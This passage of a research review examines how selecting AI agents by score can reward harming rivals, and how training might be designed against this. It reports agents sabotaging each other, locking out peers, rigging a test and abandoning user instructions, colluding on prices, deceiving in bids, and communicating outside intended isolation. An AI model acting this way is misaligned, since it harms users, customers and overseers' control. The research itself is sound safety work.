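Robots can also lower each other's scores by withdrawing help. In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) had teams of ten robots push tokens to one side of an arena. A robot could move a small token alone and earn one point. A large token needed at least two robots and earned one point for every member of the team, including those that hadn't pushed, for a total of ten.

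The researchers bred 100 teams for 300 generations, with 20 runs for each combination of team type (clones or strangers) and selection method (individual or team). In an arena with six small tokens and four large ones, teams of strangers under individual selection collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. The other three kinds of team collected a higher proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones.

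In a further experiment, the researchers changed the scoring after 300 generations. Until then, the two robots that moved a large token had received five points each, and strangers under individual selection had evolved to collect mostly large tokens, though they learned nothing during their lives. The researchers then gave one point to each of the ten team members instead. The team still earned ten points for each large token, so it would have lost nothing by behaving as before. By generation 500, however, the robots were collecting a smaller proportion of the large tokens than of the small ones, and team scores had fallen significantly.

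Here the average score fell even though the breeding rule kept favouring robots with high scores, as a flock's egg count might fall under selection for eggs. Waibel and colleagues point out that selection rewards doing better than competitors, whatever happens to absolute performance. But a robot had 999 competitors, and at most nine of them lost points when it neglected a large token. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, give a simpler reason: a robot earned as many points for pushing a small token as for pushing a large one, and small tokens were easier to move. Selection therefore caused the decline by favouring robots that increased their own scores, and the loss to team-mates was a by-product.

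Using clones prevented the collapse but reduced genetic diversity. A population of 100 clonal teams contains only 100 different genomes, compared with 1,000 in teams of unrelated robots. When the arena held only small tokens and no robot needed help, teams of unrelated robots under individual selection did best. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers equalised the number of genomes and the number of tests per genome.

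Robots don't always evolve cooperation, even when their partners are clones. In the simulations in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, a pair of robots could hunt a stag together or settle for hares. When populations started out hunting hares, cooperation evolved in only four of 30 runs, although every robot hunted with its own clone. Robots have less reason to exploit a partner they are related to, but they still have to evolve a way of working together.

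A low rate of helping can have causes other than hostility. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports ten runs of 500 generations in which robots paired with random partners helped less often than chance. The robots actively avoided situations in which they would help, but collisions are bad for robots, so keeping away from a partner may have been worthwhile for that reason alone. Robots paired with clones evolved to help a great deal.

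The three studies of lights and tokens share authors and methods, and their robots had very simple controllers, so they are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) followed them up by varying relatedness, costs and benefits, and found that altruism depended on all three. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes the token experiments as a quantitative confirmation of Hamilton's rule.

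### Agents that learn as well as evolve

Most modern game-playing agents learn during their lives, which makes the effect of selection harder to isolate. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) used population-based training on 50 agents, which played two apple-collecting games in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so agents that pick them as fast as they can end up with fewer in total. In both games, an agent could also tag another, losing 1 point itself and taking 50 away from its target.

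An agent's own average score, which included apples and tagging penalties, determined whether others copied its weights. Some agents also had a reward network, a very small neural network that turned the recent rewards of all five players into an extra internal reward. Depending on its evolved settings, this network could reward or penalise the agent for another player's success during learning. The internal reward didn't count towards the score used for selection.

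The researchers varied who played together and how the reward networks evolved. Random matching drew five agents from the whole population. Assortative matching ranked agents by recent cooperation and grouped those of similar rank. In one setup, each agent had its own reward network, which evolved according to that agent's score. In the other, all five players in a game shared one network, which evolved according to their total score.

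| Reward network | Matching | Group's total reward in Cleanup | Group's total reward in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| One per agent | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| One per agent | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by all five players | Random | Very high | Very high |

With random matching, an agent whose reward network encouraged cleaning would clean while four others ate the apples. This would lower its score and make its reward network less likely to spread. Assortative matching put such agents together, so they benefited from each other's cleaning. But assortative matching alone did not help, probably because agents without a reward network learned only from the apples they ate themselves and had no reason to clean, regardless of which agents they were matched with.

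Sharing a reward network solved the problem without assortative matching. All five players carried the same network, so a network couldn't raise its score by exploiting players with a different one, and its score included everything the group gained or lost. In the terms used for hens, the reward network had a relatedness of 1 and a group weight of 1. The rest of each agent still evolved according to that agent's own score. One of the most cooperative conditions therefore still used individual selection, but on agents whose reward network had evolved to benefit the group.

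Both solutions relied on information that agents may not have elsewhere. Reward networks received every player's exact rewards. Assortative matching needed a measure of cooperativeness, and in Harvest the researchers used how far an agent's score fell below the players' average, so an agent that was bad at finding apples would have counted as cooperative. Versions of the shared network that used the rewards players expected, rather than those they had recently received, were less stable and generally did worse.

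Learning alone could have produced the poor results without reward networks, so they are weak evidence against selection. Wang and colleagues note that self-interested learning agents typically fail to cooperate in games like these. An experiment with the same 50 agents and no copying between them would show how much selection contributed.

Tagging is closer to outright harm. A tagger loses 1 point and lowers the average of the other 49 agents by 50/49, or about 1.02 points. If selection depended on an agent's lead over that average, tagging would give almost no advantage. In a population of 25, the average would fall by about 2.1 points, and tagging would give a clear advantage.

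In Harvest, agents with their own reward networks tagged more often than agents that shared a network based on recent rewards. This could be because selection favored harming competitors, but the agents could also have been punishing greedy players, which the researchers had intended tagging to allow. Agents whose reward networks used expected rewards also tagged more, which suggests that unstable learning may have played a part.

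Selecting agents on their own results needn't make them bad team-mates. In the two-a-side football described earlier, Liu and colleagues replaced agents whose expected win rate against another agent fell below 47%, and drew team-mates at random. Over time, the agents' internal rewards shifted from short-term individual goals towards winning the match, and the agents went from chasing the ball to coordinating with each other. As in capture the flag, but unlike the robots pushing small tokens, team-mates had a shared interest, so an agent that hindered its partner also hurt its own rating.

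### Programs that win by disabling an opponent

In many contests, harming the opponent is part of the task. Floreano and Keller describe Karl Sims's simulated creatures from the 1990s, which evolved their bodies and controllers while competing for a cube in the middle of an arena. Some grew a segment so large and heavy that the opponent couldn't move it off the cube. Sims scored the creatures on gaining control of the cube, so blocking the opponent was a direct way to score well.

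Floreano and Keller also describe robot predators and prey that evolved in separate populations. Predators scored well by catching prey quickly, but they weren't competing with the prey to reproduce. After some generations, predators became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls, since they usually made the catch before they could hit one. As with the Aosta cows, the ability that declined was one the contest barely tested.

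In a 1997 student project, a program found a way to harm its opponents that nobody had intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Lehman et al., describes a class at the University of Texas at Austin in which programs competed at five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One entry used an evolved neural network that could request moves extremely far from the rest of the game. Opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the new move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

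The objective rewarded winning, and selection favored an easier way to win than playing well. The rules already let players affect each other through moves on the board, but moves could also affect opponents through their memory, which had nothing to do with the game. Lehman et al. remark that evolution often reveals that researchers asked for something different from what they thought. The anecdote shows that this can happen, but not how often.

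The Core War experiments of Kumar and colleagues are a recent and much larger example. A battle between N warriors awards N points in total, spread evenly over the time steps, and the warriors still running split each step's points equally. If both warriors in a duel survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one crashes the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5. Crashing an opponent therefore raises a warrior's score even when the opponent poses no threat.

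Average scores, like win rates, can't show whether warriors are improving, so the researchers tested them against warriors written by people. They first evolved a specialist against each of 294 human-made warriors. Together, the specialists defeated 89.1% of the human-made warriors, but each specialist defeated or tied with only 27.9% on average. A warrior that a language model wrote without any evolution beat 1.7%.

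They then ran 96 longer experiments, in which each new warrior had to beat champions from earlier rounds. Over the rounds, warriors became better at fighting human-made opponents they had never faced. Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in behaviour, though not in code. One of the strongest defeated 80% of the human-made warriors.

Warriors that split into many parallel processes tended to do best, because an opponent has to stop every process to eliminate them. Success therefore didn't depend on aggression alone. The scoring rule rewards survival as well as destruction, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from better attacks. A comparison with warriors scored only on how long they survived would help separate improvements in attack from improvements in survival.

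Crashing an opponent was the purpose of the game, so the experiment doesn't show harm emerging from a harmless objective. Kumar and colleagues suggest a future version in which many warriors evolve together in a shared environment. A warrior could then crash the programs it was competing with for a place in the next generation.

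## What is known about language-model agents?

A Core War program can do little except overwrite memory, but a language-model agent can bargain with a rival, mislead it, refuse to help it or interfere with its work. Several teams have now selected such agents by their scores in games where each agent's choices affect the others.

### Keeping the richest half

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), twelve agents played a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each round, the agents met in random pairs, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents went on to the next generation. Six new agents joined them and wrote strategies after reading those of the survivors. Every agent in a run used the same language model.

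Selecting agents by final wealth rewards stinginess. An agent that keeps one unit instead of giving it away is one unit richer and leaves its partner two units poorer, so its lead over the average of the other eleven agents grows by 1 + 2/11, or about 1.2 units. Reputation could counter this, because donors saw how much their partner had recently given and could refuse to help one that had given little.

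The researchers ran the game five times with each of three models, for ten generations per run. Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew richer over the generations, which in this game means they gave more. Those using Gemini 1.5 Flash did not improve reliably, and those using GPT-4o became slightly poorer in all five runs. Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

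Selection may not have caused all of these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, generosity will rise even if survival is random. There is also some sign of selection, because in six generations of the best Claude run, survivors had given more than the agents they displaced. This happened in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

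In another version, a donor could spend some of its own units to destroy twice as many of its partner's. By the b/(N − 1) rule, this puts the donor at a relative disadvantage, since it loses one unit for every 2/11 of a unit it takes from the average of the other eleven. Gemini agents did it anyway in 14% of encounters, and their average wealth fell substantially. Claude agents did it in fewer than one encounter in a thousand and became richer than without the option, perhaps because the threat was enough or by chance. The percentages cover whole runs, so they can't show whether selection spread the habit among Gemini agents or they had it from the start.

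### Larger groups and larger populations

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a language model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. The model wrote a strategy and turned it into code, which played against other users' code. After each generation, every user looked at one other user at random and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that combination had earned more.

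The researchers tried three games, each with groups of 4 and groups of 64. In the public goods game, players could contribute to a fund that doubled the money and shared it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the shared resource game, players harvested a stock that regrew only if enough of them held back. The table gives averages from the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the group could earn and 100% at the highest.

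| Game | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Part of the difference comes from the games themselves. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64, so a contributor loses nearly twice as much in the larger group. Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection also helped. Some groups of four consist entirely of public-spirited agents by chance, and these groups can earn enough that others copy them. This almost never happens in groups of 64.

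The harm in these games is free-riding. A player can hurt the whole group by holding back its contribution, but it can't single out a rival. The selfish strategies spread because they earned higher payoffs, much as the robots came to neglect large tokens.

Cooperation has survived selection in other experiments. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that a bias towards cooperation persisted in populations of twelve, and acknowledges that this seems to conflict with the results of Willis and colleagues. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* bred the prompts of 50 GPT-4o agents for 100 generations and also found lasting cooperation, although its stability depended heavily on which agents were connected. Both used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if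 they both defect. In that game, a player can punish a defector by defecting in return. In an anonymous group of 64, a player who stops contributing to punish defectors also hurts the cooperators, so retaliation is a much weaker deterrent.

Population size matters in a different way. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds in which to contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool. If the pool fell short of 120, the players risked losing everything they had kept. Because all six faced the same risk, whoever contributed least could expect to earn the most in the group, whether or not the pool reached 120.

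Qwen3-235B, one of the five models tested, usually paid its fair share of 2 for nine rounds and then paid nothing in the last. When a mixed group needed one more round of fair shares to reach the target, Qwen agents failed to pay in 92% of cases. They skipped the payment about as often when the group didn't need it, so the habit looks more like a quirk than a plan to exploit the others.

Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if agents copied higher earners. In a population of one group of six, Qwen did best. With a 90% risk of loss, groups selected in this way would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the model were chosen at random. In populations of seven or eight, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its share.

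These results are consistent with those of Willis and colleagues, who enlarged the groups while keeping the population at 512. Huynh and colleagues instead enlarged the population while keeping groups at six. In a larger group, each selfish act harms more agents or generosity requires a greater sacrifice, whereas in a larger population, an agent gains less by harming the few others it can affect. The calculation is limited because changing the population also changes which models meet, and the favoured model was different when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidates.

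The experiment closest to Muir's work is by Celiktemel and colleagues (2026), who bred prompts under both individual and group selection. According to a summary by Huynh and colleagues, the prompts came to defect under individual selection and stayed cooperative under group selection.

### Worse answers without any contact

Selection can also spread a bad trait among agents that never interact. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave twenty agents the same multiplication problems for 25 rounds. Each agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a different prompt, began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the system replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable agents' prompts.

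In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers had no penalty, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. At the start, the average agent used about 309 tokens, so it lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. Agents whose prompts told the model to skip its working survived longer. Average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell to 10%. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder.

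This experiment has the control that Vallinder and Hughes lacked, a third condition in which the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy in that condition rose from 38% to 67%, although the change was not statistically significant, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the fall to 10%. Accuracy fell because working carefully uses more tokens, not because the agents were scheming, since they didn't know the payment rule and received no feedback.

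Chong and colleagues bred negotiating prompts that negotiated with their rivals. In each of 40 generations, the system replaced two of the twelve prompts with new ones. To measure progress, the researchers also had the prompts negotiate with six of the original ones. When new prompts inherited short rules from successful rivals, the average score rose from 0.65 to 0.85, above the 0.77 of the best original prompt. When a model rewrote whole prompts, the average reached only 0.74.

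An agent's score in this game is the value it gets from a deal as a share of the most it could get. An agent might raise its score by finding trades that suit both sides or by taking more from its opponent. Selection improved scores, but Chong and colleagues don't report what the opponents got, so we can't tell whether the gains came at the opponents' expense.

Pilgrim and colleagues describe a study by Ying and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to showing harm to competitors. Agents bidding for contracts began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts as a result, presumably at the expense of other bidders. But each agent reflected on its results and rewrote its own instructions, so the deception came from each agent's own learning, not from copying the winners.

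### Messages that win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) selected winning messages and used them to train a model's weights. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and twenty simulated readers voted for the one they preferred. In one version of the training, the model learned to produce the winning message. In another, it also learned to predict the readers' comments.

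The trained models usually won more votes than the originals. In one test, human readers also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, picking them in 56% of 925 choices between two pitches. Harmful content, such as false claims about products, increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In Llama's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

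The messages harmed their readers. The two competing messages came from the same model and promoted the same thing, and neither could change the other. Some election messages from the trained models attacked "the radical progressive left", which was the candidate's political opponent, not a rival message. In a real market, a misleading advert could take customers from honest sellers, but the experiment had no such sellers. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones, so some of the change could have come from training a model on its own messages, regardless of which ones won.

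Agents that mislead their audience don't always win, either. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents that could see each other's standings chose content to post and competed for points. The top three finishers chose the most harmful kind of content least often, and the bottom two chose it most often. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices. The tournament didn't breed new agents from the winners, but doing so would have favored agents that chose the most harmful content less often.

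### Three copies with conflicting orders

Instructions alone can also make agents hostile, without any breeding. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models debating in groups became more aggressive, inflammatory and boastful when their prompt stressed competition. Without that prompt, they hardly competed, apart from a little boasting.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a more serious conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of one model access to the same computer and told each one to rewrite a program on it in a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the others. Episodes lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 for each model.

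Every model tested sabotaged other agents. The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the computer and disguised their own work so the others would leave it alone. Some agents gave up. In other episodes, one agent won by removing the others' access.

Many episodes ended in a truce, but the share varied greatly between models. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's more capable models, reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In a successful truce, the agents typically realised they had conflicting orders, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. Some apologised, and one Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had not.

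The 98% figure describes only how the conflicts ended. Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to test which language ran fastest and let the winner keep the program. The agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others conceded, abandoning their users' instructions.

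Anthropic suspects that the outcome depends partly on how well a model accounts for the other agents' goals, and partly on whether it stops to ask a person when it should. Neither explanation involves selection, and the experiment gives little reason to add it. The program could end up in only one language, so an agent could carry out its instructions only if the other two failed or gave way. The three agents also had the same weights, so they had no inherited differences for selection to act on, and nobody copied the winner.

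Cloned robots evolved to help each other only over hundreds of generations of selection. As in self-play, sharing weights doesn't by itself make an agent help its copies.

Anthropic's other experiments suggest that the conflicting orders mattered a lot. When Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a game together, the older models made conflicting changes and abandoned many of them, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided working on the same files. Anthropic describes this as poor coordination and reports no sabotage. This is only a rough control because the task was different. A better control would give three copies the original task but ask them all to use the same language.

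Agents also harmed each other as a by-product of pursuing their own goals, like the hen with a big appetite. In another experiment, they had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, and each checked the queue up to 30 times a second to try to get its own jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

### Sellers that stopped competing

In the same report, Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each bought the same product at the same wholesale price, resold it and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

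The agents here harmed their customers. They protected each other's profits because that protected their own, whereas an agent that wanted to damage its rivals would have undercut them. Each agent was trying to earn as much as possible, not to earn more than the others. Undercutting would have been more attractive if the market had kept only the seller with the biggest lead over its rivals.

Pilgrim and colleagues report a similar result from Tian (2026), in which a language model wrote strategic advice for two sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices. The ability to cooperate with rivals is therefore not always a safety feature, because it can keep prices high as well as end a fight over a shared computer.

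### Agents trained alone

A simpler explanation for the sabotage is that developers have mostly trained and tested these models without peer agents. Anthropic says that agents work well with other agents they can treat as tools, with clear requests and replies, but have trouble with long-running peers that have their own goals. A model could score very well on tasks it does alone without anyone learning how it behaves when another agent undoes its work.

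Anthropic compared finished models that differ in many ways, rather than the same model before and after solitary training, so its results can't show whether such training makes agents more hostile or simply fails to make them less so. This limits the analogy with the commercial hens that laid best in single cages and died in large numbers in shared ones, because Muir had a control line from the same stock. If solitary training steadily made models more hostile, we might also expect newer models to make peace less often, but the newer Mythos 5 nearly always made peace.

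Testing a model only with its own copies can be just as misleading. In the game run by Huynh and colleagues, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target every time. When a Qwen agent replaced one of the six, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which usually contributed slightly more than their share, could still reach the target when a Qwen agent replaced one of them.

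Some developers train agents together. OpenAI has said that it trains agents that communicate while working on the same task, and that a few agents without the tools for this found their own ways to collaborate during training. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research examined an incident in which some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own test scores to obtain information for the others. This broke the rules of the test but helped the other agents.

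## How can training be designed so that harm to rivals is not rewarded?

Selection spreads harm only if candidates can affect each other, differ in how much harm they do, pass those differences on, and score or rank better for doing harm. Developers can try to remove any of these conditions. The evidence that this works comes mostly from animals and simple robots. Experiments on AI agents have usually measured team performance rather than how much the agents harm each other.

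### Keeping candidates apart

Giving each candidate its own copy of the task prevents candidates from affecting each other, so none can gain by harming a rival, whatever the scoring rule. Muir's hens didn't kill each other when caged singly, and robots selected on their individual scores in groups of unrelated robots did better with their signal lights disabled. Language models would need a separate sandbox for every attempt, which takes extra computing power.

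Isolation can also fail without anyone realising it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that the company meant to keep apart but that could all reach an internal service for installing software. They used it to leave each other messages as files. Staff noticed some of this in May, but those who handled a security problem with the same service in July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. The agents mostly used the channel to help each other, but a shared service could also let one agent spoil another's work. OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and more monitoring.

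To check whether candidates are isolated from each other, a training team can run the same candidate many times alongside different ones. If its average score depends on which others are running, the candidates are affecting each other somehow.

Perfect isolation removes the reward for harming rivals but, as with the commercial hens, doesn't select against such harm. Agents that never meet also get no practice in sharing.

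### Fixed opponents and larger pools

When a task needs an opponent, a training team can score candidates against a fixed panel of opponents instead of against each other. Panel members don't compete for selection, so a prompt that makes a negotiating agent refuse a deal in order to hurt its opponent loses points without setting back a competitor.

Chong and colleagues kept a panel of original prompts, but only to measure progress. They selected prompts by their scores against current rivals and didn't test selection against a fixed standard, so their experiment can't show whether selecting against a panel would produce less aggressive negotiators. They count a run as progress only if its final average score against the panel beats the best original prompt's score, because the average can rise merely because selection discards the weaker original prompts.

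Once most candidates can beat the whole panel, their results against it no longer show which are better. The training team can then add frozen copies of recent champions to the panel, as Kumar and colleagues did in Core War. A panel also doesn't discourage attacks that raise the attacker's own score, so a Doom agent scored on kills would still benefit from shooting panel members.

Comparing each candidate with more rivals is simpler, but it requires more attempts at every question. Under the b/(N − 1) rule, doubling the pool roughly halves the benefit of harming one rival. In the shared sandbox, an attempt that gives up 0.05 of reward to take 0.5 from another gains an advantage only in groups of up to ten attempts. A larger pool doesn't help if an attack damages everyone, or if an agent can pick out the one rival just ahead of it. In the OpenAI incident, the agents' heavy use of the shared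 service eventually crashed it, and an outage like that can affect every agent that relies on the service.

### Teams of copies

When a candidate's teammates are all copies of itself, relatedness is 1, so the candidate suffers all the harm it does to them. Robots grouped with clones evolved useful signals even when the researchers selected individuals, and cloning is much easier with software than with hens. But the scoring has to count what happens to every copy, because a copy that learns only from its own reward can still learn to harm the others, as in self-play.

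Teams of copies reduce diversity, as they did among the token-pushing robots. They also give agents no experience with strangers, and in Huynh and colleagues' game, a group that worked well with its own copies did badly with an outsider. Testing each candidate in mixed teams as well as teams of copies would reduce this problem, as long as the team's score counts in both.

### Rewarding the whole team

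If every member of a team receives the team's total reward, an agent can't improve its score by taking from a teammate. Wang and colleagues' agents cooperated when they shared a reward network that evolved according to the group's total. But a shared reward doesn't show which agents earned it.

Tumer and Wolpert explain in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that learning from a team's result gets harder as the team grows, because each agent's effect is lost among everyone else's. In their experiment, 100 agents each decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set, and the aim was to make the devices' errors cancel out. Agents that received only the team's result had difficulty learning.

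A shared reward can also encourage free riding. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs of language models in which a "Thinker" wrote out reasoning and a "Solver" used it to answer a mathematics problem. They note that some Solvers do better without the Thinker. Under a shared reward, such a Solver's correct answers would reinforce the Thinker's unhelpful reasoning.

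Software has an advantage over livestock here, because a training team can put the same candidate in many teams. Suppose each candidate joins k teams of n, with different unrelated partners each time. If effects add up and chance plays no part, the correlation between its average team score and its total breeding value is

1/√(1 + (n − 1)/k).

The correlation between a candidate's own contribution and its average team score is 0.5 if it works in one team of four, as it is for hens. If each candidate works in nine teams, the correlation rises to 0.87, and a free rider would usually have a poor record. For 40 candidates, that means running 90 teams instead of ten.

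The title *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) suggests a system that selects whole groups. In this system, coding agents rewrite their own tools and working methods. In each round, two parent agents pool their records of what they tried and what failed, and each produces a modified version of itself. The best resulting agent solved 71.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, compared with 56.7% for a method in which agents learned only from their own records. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the results were 88.3% and 68.3%. Both methods produced the same number of agents, and each SWE-bench run cost about $13,000.

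However, the system chooses each parent by multiplying its own test score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much the problems it solves differ from those that similar agents solve. Agents take the tests separately, and no group receives a score. The gain therefore comes from sharing experience and is little evidence of whether group selection reduces harm. Neither method rewards sabotage, because neither lets one agent affect another's test.

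### Mixing own and team scores

A weighted mix of an agent's own score and its team-mates' scores is a less noisy reward than the team score alone, but if the weight on team-mates' scores is small, the mix may still reward harm. In the earlier example with unrelated hens, pecking was rewarded whenever the group weight g was below two-thirds.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate how much of its own reward each agent can keep if cooperation is to be its best choice whatever the others do. The public goods game shows how the answer can depend on group size. Suppose each of n players keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The fund doubles every contribution, so putting in one unit changes the contributor's payoff by 2/n − 1 and everyone else's by 2/n. After sharing, the contributor's reward changes by

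s(2/n − 1) + (1 − s)(2/n) = 2/n − s.

Contributing therefore benefits a player only if s, the share of its own reward that it keeps, is below 2/n. Players in groups of 4 can keep almost half of their own reward, but players in groups of 64 can keep only about 3%. Willis, Du and colleagues find that in other games, if agents can share more with some partners than with others, cooperation doesn't always become harder to achieve as the number of players grows.

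The right mix also depends on the task. The reward networks that Wang and colleagues evolved for their two apple games had different settings. In Cleanup, it was enough to reward agents when other players earned rewards, whereas Harvest seemed to need a more complicated rule to stop players from taking too many apples. A training team that sets the weight by hand should therefore test it on each new task.

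### Difference rewards

A difference reward pays an agent for the difference it makes to the team. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares it to the change in the overall result if the agent "had never existed". In the usual form, the reward of agent i is

D_i = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, but with a default in place of agent i's),

where G is the team's result. The agent can't affect the second term, so anything it does to raise its reward raises the team's result by the same amount. Tumer and Wolpert show that this is true whatever the default. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from other agents' actions. Their best results came from subtracting the average result over the actions the agent might have taken.

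Suppose three coding agents share a server and would each score 10 if they behaved like their common ancestor. Selection has changed them as follows, and their scores now add up to 35.

| Agent | Effect on own score | Effect on each partner | Own score | Team total with ancestor in its place | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | −4 | 17 | 37 | −2 |
| B | +2 | +1 | 8 | 31 | +4 |
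| C | +3 | 0 | 10 | 32 | +3 |

Agent A has the highest score, but the team would do better if the ancestor replaced it. Agent B has the lowest score and the highest difference reward. Each agent's difference reward equals its direct effect plus twice its social effect, which is the formula for total breeding value in groups of three.

Total breeding value and a difference reward can give different results because total breeding value covers only heritable effects, averaged over the partners a candidate might have, while a difference reward reflects what happened in one team, including luck and anything the agent learned there.

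They also differ when agents' effects aren't additive. If B and C both fix the same fault, the team would do equally well if only one of them fixed it, so neither gets credit. Similarly, if two agents both delete a third agent's file, replacing just one of them with the ancestor wouldn't save the file, so neither is penalized. A breeder who found this trait in both agents would want to remove it from both.

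The choice of default also matters when a training team compares agents with each other. If the team removes each agent without replacing it, the difference rewards become 9 for A and 10 for B and C. A's harm nearly disappears from the comparison because A gets credit for work the ancestor would have done anyway. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients (2020)* notes that choosing a default can be difficult. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space (2026)* draws the default at random from the agent's own past actions, which is similar to using an ancestor.

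The best recent evidence comes from a firefighting simulation in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026), which trained teams of eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft). To calculate an agent's difference reward, the simulator replayed each step without that agent's firefighting but with the same random spread of the fire. The burn score, which measures how long each part of the map burned, was 20.9% with difference rewards and 26.6% with a shared reward. In all eight paired runs, difference rewards also beat a reward for treating cells in or next to the fire.

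This experiment shows that difference rewards help agents contribute, but it doesn't test whether those rewards prevent harm. Firefighting in the simulator can't make the fire worse, so an agent's reward is never negative. A ground crew can get in an aircraft's way, because aircraft aren't allowed to drop water next to a crew. But the replay leaves everyone's position unchanged, so blocking a drop doesn't lower the crew's reward.

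Replaying every step requires an extra run for each agent and a simulator that can return to any moment. A common shortcut is to train a neural network to predict what the team would have achieved if an agent had acted differently. In Moghaddasi's tests, agents trained this way did no better than those with a shared reward. The networks predicted the team's overall result well but overestimated the effect of single actions by a factor of 9 to 42.

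Li and colleagues tried a version for language models, rewarding the Thinker according to how much better the Solver did with the Thinker's reasoning than without it. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Other results varied widely. On a set of competition problems, one model improved from 20% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. The method also required extra runs and checking, so some of the gains may come from more computing power. Li and colleagues couldn't reward the Solver in the same way, because without a Solver there is no answer to score.

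### Penalties and safety scores

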